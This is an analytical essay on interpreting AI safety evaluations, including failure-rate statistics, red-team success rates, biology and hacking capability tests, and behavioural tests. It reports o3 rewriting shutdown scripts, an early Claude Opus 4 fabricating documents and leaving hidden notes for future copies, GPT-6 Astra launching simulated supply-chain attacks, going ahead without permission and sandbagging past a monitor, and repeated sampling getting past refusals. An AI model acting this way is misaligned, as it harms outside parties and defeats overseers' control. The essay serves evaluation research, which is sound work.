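A clean run and a single failure carry equal evidence when the failure rate p is ln 2 / n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that rate is 0.133%, or about 1 in 750. Above it, the clean run is the stronger evidence. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean run would be quite surprising.

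In the top two rows of the table, even the failure favours the safer hypothesis, because a dangerous model with a failure rate above about 0.27% should have failed more than once. Rates between about 0.13% and 0.27% are the only ones at which the failure points to danger but the clean run outweighs it.

These results depend heavily on what counts as safe. In the example of the deleted files, one deletion in 200 runs remained unexplained. If a dangerous model deletes files this way in 1% of runs and an acceptable one does so in 0.5%, that result lowers the odds of danger by a factor of about 1.4. But if an acceptable model should do it in only 0.01% of runs, the same result raises the odds about 14-fold. The common intuition about single failures is therefore mostly right for behaviour that should almost never happen. A developer should state the acceptable rate before testing, so that it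 can't choose one afterwards that makes the failure look harmless.

### Rates and possibilities

A safety claim can be about how often a model does something ("this model gives harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time") or about whether it can do it at all ("this model can break into a well-defended network without human help"). One verified demonstration proves that a model can do something, but no number of clean tests proves that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Navaie adds that a capable model has effectively unlimited possible inputs, so no finite set of tests can cover them.

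To verify a demonstration, testers have to rule out, for example, that a person supplied the crucial step or that the network was easier to enter than they thought. If their checks let through a false demonstration 1% of the time, a demonstration that passes the checks raises the odds that the model has the ability 100-fold. A clean run barely changes those odds. Kaur warns against comparing this figure of 100 with the likelihood ratio for a failure rate, because the two ratios concern different questions.

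Developers and critics often talk past each other when the developer reports that the model refused 99.9% of harmful requests and the critic publishes a harmful answer. Both can be right. The failure rate matters most when the harm is an insulting reply, but the mere possibility of getting a working recipe for a weapon may be enough to justify a halt, because one person can extract it and share it with everyone.

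A model that rarely gives a harmful answer on the first attempt can still give one when the same request is repeated many times. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safeguards. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on each attempt, someone who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

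For a single prompt, evaluators can even prove that the risk is at least a certain size. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it might produce next, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a given answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true risk, even if the search misses most of the harmful answers. Their upper bounds come from ordinary sampling and hold only at a stated level of confidence.

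### Why a red team's success rate isn't enough

A red team that breaks most unsafe models still provides little evidence if it breaks safe ones almost as often. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If that team fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much for a model that fails 0.1% of the time.

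Another team breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of only 1.5, and if it succeeds, they rise by about 6%, compared with ninefold for the first team. Both teams could advertise a 90% success rate on unsafe models, but the second team's success would be almost no evidence for a halt.

A red team should first try its methods on a model that definitely has the dangerous ability and another that everyone considers acceptable. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build the first kind of model but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against it.

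*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds that published attack success rates often can't show which of two models is safer. One reason is that some studies allow one attempt per request while others take the best of many. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single attempt will have a success rate of about 40% in a study that allows 50 attempts.

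The number of trials is also easy to overstate. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody got detailed answers to all ten. Those hours are not 3,000 independent trials, because each person learned from earlier attempts. Kaur would count a whole campaign as one trial. Even if each person counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate, so as many as 160 or so of 10,000 similar attackers might succeed.

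### False alarms from many tests

Suppose a developer runs 100 independent tests and flags any result that a model with nothing wrong would produce only 5% of the time. If nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the developer should expect about five.

An independent repeat removes most false alarms. If the developer reruns each flagged test with fresh prompts, the probability of two false alarms on a given test is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that at least one of the 100 tests gives a false alarm both times is about 22%, and a second repeat lowers it to 1.2%. The repeats have to be independent, because a bug in the test setup will produce the same false alarm every time.

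Repeating tests also discards some real problems. Suppose 5 of the 100 tests each cover a real problem and catch it 80% of the time. The first round gives about four real flags and five false ones. After one repeat, about three real flags remain and most likely no false ones.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 100 tests would have to reach 0.05%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. Neither works properly if analysts choose what to measure after seeing the data, because they have in effect run many more tests than they report. Analysts can avoid this by fixing the measures and cutoffs in advance, as the investigators in the hormone trial did.

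*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents report false patterns when they search another model's behaviour. The patterns were harmless, such as an image generator drawing most cats in one colour. The researchers tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the agents relied on their own judgement, 40% to 95% of their discoveries were false. A statistical filter brought this down to around 10%, but also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

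Madras and colleagues distinguish a failure case, which is one bad output, from a failure mode, which is a pattern that predicts when bad outputs will occur. A complete log is enough to establish a failure case. A tester who concludes from that log that the model deletes files whenever it is short of time is claiming a failure mode, and needs new trials to support the claim. The filter misses about a third of the real patterns, so, like Rule 702, it is better suited to deciding on withdrawals than to deciding whether to start an investigation.

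Looking for many problems at once also weakens a clean result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. The analysis assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and it allowed for up to ten kinds. Under those assumptions, finding nothing new ruled out rates above 0.00286%, or about 29 cases per million conversations. That bound is nearly seven times the one given by the rule of three.

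### When the assumptions fail

Most of these calculations assume that trials are independent, that the tests resemble real use, and that the model behaves the same way in both.

Trials often aren't independent because testers write many prompts from the same template. If each template has 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur found a related problem in Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The report states that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but testers sampled five answers to each prompt. Users receive individual answers, and readers can't work out from the report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

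Even a huge number of independent trials can't show how a model behaves in use if the prompts are unrepresentative of that use. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's standard tests with usage records from four successive models. All four scored 0.0% unsafe on the extremism test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. In actual use, their rates of extremist content were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, in order of release. The researchers also had each new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. This method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall each time, but it put the last rate at 1.3 instead of 4.6.

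Kaur found that the prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of real user queries. The benchmarks can still be useful, since they are meant to resemble attacks and most users aren't attackers. But nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

The last assumption fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would do this throughout testing. A dangerous model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean run, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.1. A clean run can therefore cut the odds of danger tenfold at most, however many prompts the developer uses.

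## Tests of what a model can do

Counting harmful answers shows how often a model gives them, but not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Testing that directly would risk causing the harm, so testers use safer and usually easier tasks, then infer from the results whether the model could help with the real ones.

### How testers build a finding

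These tests usually start with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how an AI model would help them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes one in which people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Threat models involve a lot of guesswork. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* draws its scenarios from case studies and expert surveys, among other sources, but calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

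Testers then pick a proxy task, a less dangerous task that needs some of the same skills. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, and the model must identify which of several statements about it are true. In the next step, called elicitation, testers give the model tools, improve the prompts, and often use a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals.

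A score means little without a comparison and a threshold. SecureBio gave its questions to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score that put an expert in the top fifth. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 56%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Small choices in how a test is scored can change the result. OpenAI used a threshold of 80%, the experts' consensus score, for a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory know-how. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI relies on the higher figure to avoid underestimating the model, which is sensible because a user who gets past the refusals might get the answers. But 90% is an upper bound, since Astra may have answered some of the refused questions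 incorrectly had it tried.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be hard to set and test. The Forum is an industry body whose members have all published frontier AI frameworks.

### Shown, or not ruled out

Anthropic divides its tests into "rule-in" and "rule-out" tests. A rule-in test aims to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it typically requires a trial with human participants. A rule-out test aims to show that the model is below the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 were rule-out tests. Rule-out tests work best when they use a task that is easier than the real one. A model that fails the easier task despite good elicitation probably can't do the real one, though passing it is much weaker evidence that the model can.

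On two long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the ability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Scores in between called for more testing.

A developer could add safeguards only when tests show a dangerous ability, or as soon as tests fail to rule one out. A score of 65% on one of those tasks would have no consequences under the first standard but could trigger safeguards under the second. The second standard requires little evidence, so under the cost formula it suits responses that are a small burden compared with the possible harm. It also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because a developer that skips the tests can't rule anything out. American chemical law had the opposite effect, giving manufacturers a reason not to look for hazards.

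This standard's weakness is that nobody can rule out anything completely. Unless the developer decides in advance how much doubt is acceptable, it can apply the standard to every model or only when convenient.

### The biology trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial that measured uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it.

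Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
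| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that figure to rule the danger out.

That caution looks right for such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of about 2.9 times, above the acceptable level. In a group of nine, one person scoring 27 points lower would have been enough to reduce the average that much. The trial also couldn't have shown an uplift of five times, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only four. It could therefore help rule the danger out, but was unlikely to confirm it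 by that measure.

The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one virology task, above the rule-in mark, and 72% on the other, between the rule-out and rule-in marks. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the threshold of 27. Deloitte's red-teamers found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the uplift trial also made a critical error.

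Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards, although both of the model's virology scores (55% and about 64%) were also in the middle zone. The company gave more weight to Sonnet 4's weaker results in the trial and in red-teaming. The zones were therefore only a guide, and Anthropic decided by weighing all the evidence together.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards and might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. In Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that participants did significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. The improvement he described doesn't mean the model had crossed the threshold.

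The safeguards also caused fairly little disruption. They were mainly programs that block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic expected them to raise computing costs moderately and wrongly block some requests. Withdrawing the model on the same evidence would have been much harder to defend.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg of the institute Epoch AI question whether such tests measure the real danger. They ask how Anthropic reached its conclusion and what the industry's biology tests can establish. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

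### ChatGPT agent and a precaution that lasted

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's threshold for High capability is that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this threshold, but it treated the system as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) traces this approach to June 2025, when the company described how it was preparing for models near the threshold.

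More than a year later, OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology on a precautionary basis. Astra scored above the threshold on three of four tests. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It says studies of people working in real laboratories might eventually change its conclusion.

This is a general problem with the standard. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and a test that every new model passes can't rule out the danger in any of them. Any safeguards added as a precaution stay in place until somebody pays for a slower, more realistic study. A developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger should probably also plan the study that could show they are unnecessary.

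### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because of its hacking ability. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave 11 founding partners, such as Amazon Web Services and Apple, access through a programme called Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

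The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation, in which Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

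Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating how special Mythos Preview was. The security company Aisle tested smaller, cheaper public models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and the models recognised many of them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites this result and says that it is unclear how big an advance the new models are and that there is no reason to think Mythos Preview is unique.

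Aisle's test was easier than what Anthropic said its model had done, because Aisle gave the small models the relevant piece of code instead of having them search a whole operating system for flaws. A fair comparison would start all the models from the same point and count their false alarms. Aisle did show that part of the skill was already widely available, which affects how much danger one more model adds. It didn't show that a small model could have found the flaws unaided.

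Outsiders couldn't settle the argument by repeating Anthropic's tests because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, Anthropic had redacted key parts of its risk report and relied heavily on its own methods. But maintainers of the affected software could check the individual flaws. Mozilla reported later that April that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a previous round. This difference is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the advance was mostly marketing.

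The sceptics had a better case that Mythos Preview's abilities were not unique. Just Security noted that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading American models within months, and that at least one group had already accessed Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Restricting a model under these conditions mainly gives defenders more time. By September, OpenAI had a model that could do much the same work.

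### OpenAI's pause on GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
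- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, while other work on the model continued. Axios first reported the decision in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Another Axios article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

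At least one early news report treated "can't rule out" as "has shown". On August 18, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI's own post that day said only that preliminary evidence suggested it might. The company confirmed the rating two weeks later, after more tests. By then it had restarted the large training run it had been holding back, although some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

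#### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI put little trust in the result because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to use the flaw that testers had supplied, then attacked with a different one it recalled from memory. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

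The strongest evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had built a working attack on a widely used browser. When the experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, they told Astra to attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

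Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on targets with every available protection in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 assistants at once, whereas Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The two groups may also have meant different things by "hardened". But OpenAI's definition requires success against *many* well-protected systems, and the published trials with experts cover only one browser and one operating system. Concluding that Astra could defeat many such systems was therefore a judgement, though a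 reasonable one given how quickly it defeated both targets.

#### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's framework allows a release if the safeguards are good enough. For Astra, they had to cover both malicious users and the model acting without permission. A permanent halt would also have kept the model from people who want to find and fix flaws in their own software.

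The company therefore tried to keep the ability from people who might abuse it. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for a demonstration attack on a known flaw. It completed 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company also monitored the model's use of tools and trained it to respect limits on what it may do. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where an attacker tries to talk the model out of refusing, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

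Roughly one request in 12 still gets past the model's own refusals, so a lot depends on the other safeguards. Four outside red teams attacked the whole system and found no serious way around its safeguards. But OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with attacks, and the company says it has since taken steps against them.

OpenAI had a weaker kind of evidence for releasing Astra than for rating it Critical. It based the rating largely on having watched the model succeed, but based the release largely on attackers' failure to defeat the safeguards, which can't prove that the next attack will fail. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) added that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's figures when Astra came out.

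Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company, and called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. He objects to building such systems at all, so better tests of Astra's safeguards wouldn't resolve his objection.

### Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

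Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, but didn't open it to the public. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google said it wanted to avoid misuse by hackers. Google didn't say the model had misbehaved, and it voluntarily gave the U.S. government early access.

Google delayed Argon's general release but did not refuse it. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described the model as "rolling out soon". Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that vetted security teams got the model first, without the usual guardrails. Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* justifies the early access by arguing that governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications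 companies need a head start because attackers could use the same abilities.

A finding like the hospital flaw is good evidence for this kind of halt because the software's maintainers can confirm it and it shows what an attacker could do with the same access. It would be weaker evidence for withholding the model indefinitely, because defenders gain little from a head start once they have fixed what they can and rivals have caught up.

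### Do the tests overstate the danger or understate it?

Critics of the biology tests say that answering questions or writing a plan is a long way from making a weapon. Anthropic largely agrees. It calls written uplift trials "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world, where people also need materials, persistence and practical skill. It also says experts disagree about how much of a barrier practical skill is.

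The best evidence for the critics comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in mid-2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to virology. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. A twofold improvement in written plans may therefore lead to little improvement in laboratory work. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence of what a novice could do with Astra.

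Tests can also overstate an ability when the answers are in the training data, as in the ExploitBench case. Some of Anthropic's computational biology tasks were meant to measure how a model handles new problems, but Anthropic found that models could do very well on them by searching the literature or remembering published results.

The usual reply is that testers rarely see a model at its best. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, extra training or longer runs could bring out more ability. For example, a test limited to 24 hours would have recorded Astra's attack on the browser as a failure, and someone might have reported that the model couldn't attack a modern browser.

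A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous if the proxy is too easy, and a low score doesn't prove that it is safe if the elicitation was weak. A developer that accepts both criticisms may conclude that it doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. The choice between the two standards matters most in that case.

Overstating a model's ability is probably the bigger worry in biology tests, and understating it the bigger worry in hacking tests, at least for targets that nobody is actively defending. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a set of creative biology questions, the model scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic used the average because a real attacker wouldn't know which answer was right. A hacker usually would know, since an attack on a program either works or doesn't, so the best of many attempts is a fairer measure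 of hacking ability. Hacking tests can also use the same software people use every day, which makes them less likely to mislead as a proxy for real attacks.

For either subject, a developer that reports that a model lacks an ability should state how long the model worked, what tools it had and how many attempts it made. These details won't help if the model underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning detected less than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong.

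## Tests of whether a model will misbehave

A model that can break into a browser may never do so unless someone asks. Behavioural tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it follows its instructions when a task turns out to be hard. Their results are harder to interpret than those of capability tests, because a single bad act doesn't show why the model did it or whether it would do it again.

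### What a behavioural finding has to establish

In the case of the deleted files, a tester who wants the model withdrawn has to establish four things:

- the deletions happened
- the model wasn't following a fair reading of its instructions
- the result survives changes of wording
- the result bears on how people will really use the model

The tester needs a full log, not just a grader's verdict, to show that the deletions happened, because graders can be badly wrong about rare events. For example, OpenAI's monitor for misbehaviour has a top severity level for actions that look like part of a wider plan. OpenAI reports that only false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor have triggered that level.

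The instructions matter because two of the three deletions followed a request to "clean up the folder". OpenAI has measured how much difference clearer rules make. It had models work in realistic email, sales and project-management software, where vague requests and confusing permissions could lead to mistakes but every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra, caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of these tests. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell by more than half, to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, which suggests that missing rules weren't the cause of the leaks.

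Misbehavior in a test is weak evidence against a model if a careful new employee could have misread the instruction. But real users often write unclear instructions, and a model that usually picks the most drastic reading will cause trouble even if each reading is defensible.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can have large effects, so a result from running one prompt 200 times may hold only for that prompt. Writing the task in ten different ways and running each version 20 times takes no more computing power and gives a much more general result.

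Relevance to real use is usually the hardest to show, because testers often build a scenario to provoke bad behaviour. In one OpenAI test, an agent doing a browsing task comes across a simulated message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. OpenAI kept revising the test until it produced the behaviour they were looking for. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. The test is useful for comparing the two models, but the 52% figure doesn't measure how often Sol would do this in ordinary work.

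A short hold needs only the first of these, and the tester can work on the other three while it lasts.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown. The model was solving simple maths problems on a computer when a message warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Without instructions on how to treat a shutdown, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs, for example by rewriting the shutdown script. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

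In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda attributed this behavior to ambiguous instructions, though many people had taken it as a sign of self-preservation. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same situation and read its reasoning, where the shutdown appeared mainly as an obstacle to finishing the problems. The prompt asked for two incompatible things without saying which took priority. When the researchers added that allowing a shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the interference stopped completely.

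Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. How often the models interfered varied a lot with the clarity of the instruction, as the DeepMind explanation predicts. But some models interfered even when the prompt explicitly told them not to, in up to 97% of runs. They were also more likely to interfere when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain that, since models are supposed to give system prompts more authority.

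The DeepMind result is strong evidence against a survival motive, at least in Gemini, but weaker evidence against the more modest claim that models sometimes disable a shutdown to finish a task. The modest claim matters more to a company about to release an agent, because an off switch that works only with carefully worded instructions is unreliable. Still, the obvious response is to change the instructions or the training and test again. A recall would need evidence that models interfere with shutdown under the instructions customers actually use.

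### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company. Apollo found more strategic deception in this version than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

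Anthropic published this advice in its system card for Opus 4. It released the model anyway because it had changed the model since Apollo's tests. The early version had been far too ready to obey harmful system prompts, a defect Anthropic said it had largely fixed. That defect could explain a lot of what Apollo saw, since Apollo's scenarios gave the model a goal and pushed it to pursue that goal strongly. Apollo did not formally assess the final version. Anthropic ran its own tests, some similar to Apollo's, and concluded that the final model was not much more worrying than others already in use.

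Apollo's evidence was strong enough to halt the version it had tested, which was never released. The disagreement is about who had to show that the fix worked. Boeing had to convince outside regulators of this after the 737 MAX crashes, but Anthropic could decide for itself. Apollo's later tests of GPT-6 Astra took three days, so a delay long enough to repeat the Opus 4 scenarios on the final model would probably have been a small burden for Anthropic. By the cost formula, that delay would have been justified even if the fix was very likely to have worked.

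### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes this kind of research more generally. It compares studies of "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals that the developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some researchers believed she had invented a word for the swan. She may just have been signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could form sentences, but when he reviewed the recordings, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made.

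Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. They object to its reliance on striking anecdotes, experiments without control conditions, vague theories of what scheming is, and words like "wants" and "pretends" that imply a motive nobody has tested. In one often-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 told a freelance worker it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A researcher was prompting the model along the way, so it is unclear how much of the deception came from GPT-4. They call for better experiments and don't conclude that scheming is impossible or unimportant.

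The criticism is mostly fair, but it matters less for some halts than one might expect. A single verified log can prove that a model can act a certain way without being asked, and many of these demonstrations are meant to prove only that. A halt also needn't depend on motive, since an agent that deletes a customer's backups does the same harm whether it was scheming or careless.

Motive matters more for predicting what a model will do next. Clearer instructions should help a careless model, but a scheming one might follow them only when it expects somebody to check. A tester who calls a model "scheming" is therefore predicting its behavior, and needs the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

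AI researchers can at least run such controls much more easily than Terrace could. Later in 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which measured covert rule-breaking in more than 180 test environments instead of relying on a few transcripts. They reported that a new kind of training cut o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%.

### The UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

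The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a control of this kind when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. It built the test after several incidents in which AI agents attacked real outside systems during security exercises, including one of its own in July 2026.

In the scenario, Astra has to solve a difficult hacking exercise. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The test measures whether the model keeps to the exercise or starts attacking other people's systems. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

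Astra tried supply-chain attacks, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. It contributed harmful code to an open-source project outside the exercise and created fake identities to deceive the developers. It sometimes made useful contributions first to win their trust. How often it did such things depended on the wording:

| What the instructions said about internet access | Runs with attacks outside the exercise | Rate |
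|---|---|---|
| Nothing explicit | 60 of 499 | 12.0% |
| More explicitly off limits | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

Clearer wording removed about 97% of the attacks, much as it did in the DeepMind study, but attacks still occurred in 2 of 500 exercises. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Even the observed rate of 0.4% would mean 40 attacks in 10,000 similar exercises.

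The 12% figure also deserves more weight than the charge of ambiguity suggests, because someone hired to break into one machine wouldn't assume they could attack strangers just because the instructions didn't mention the internet. In a subset of runs likely to produce this behaviour, Astra's reasoning covered the limits of the task every time. The model tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, some of which it had recognised as automated.

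OpenAI had meanwhile presented Astra as its "most aligned model". 

OpenAI based this partly on its own test, which also measures whether a model goes beyond its task when a hacking exercise is too hard. OpenAI planted two vulnerable services next to the real target. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a serious attack on them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol.

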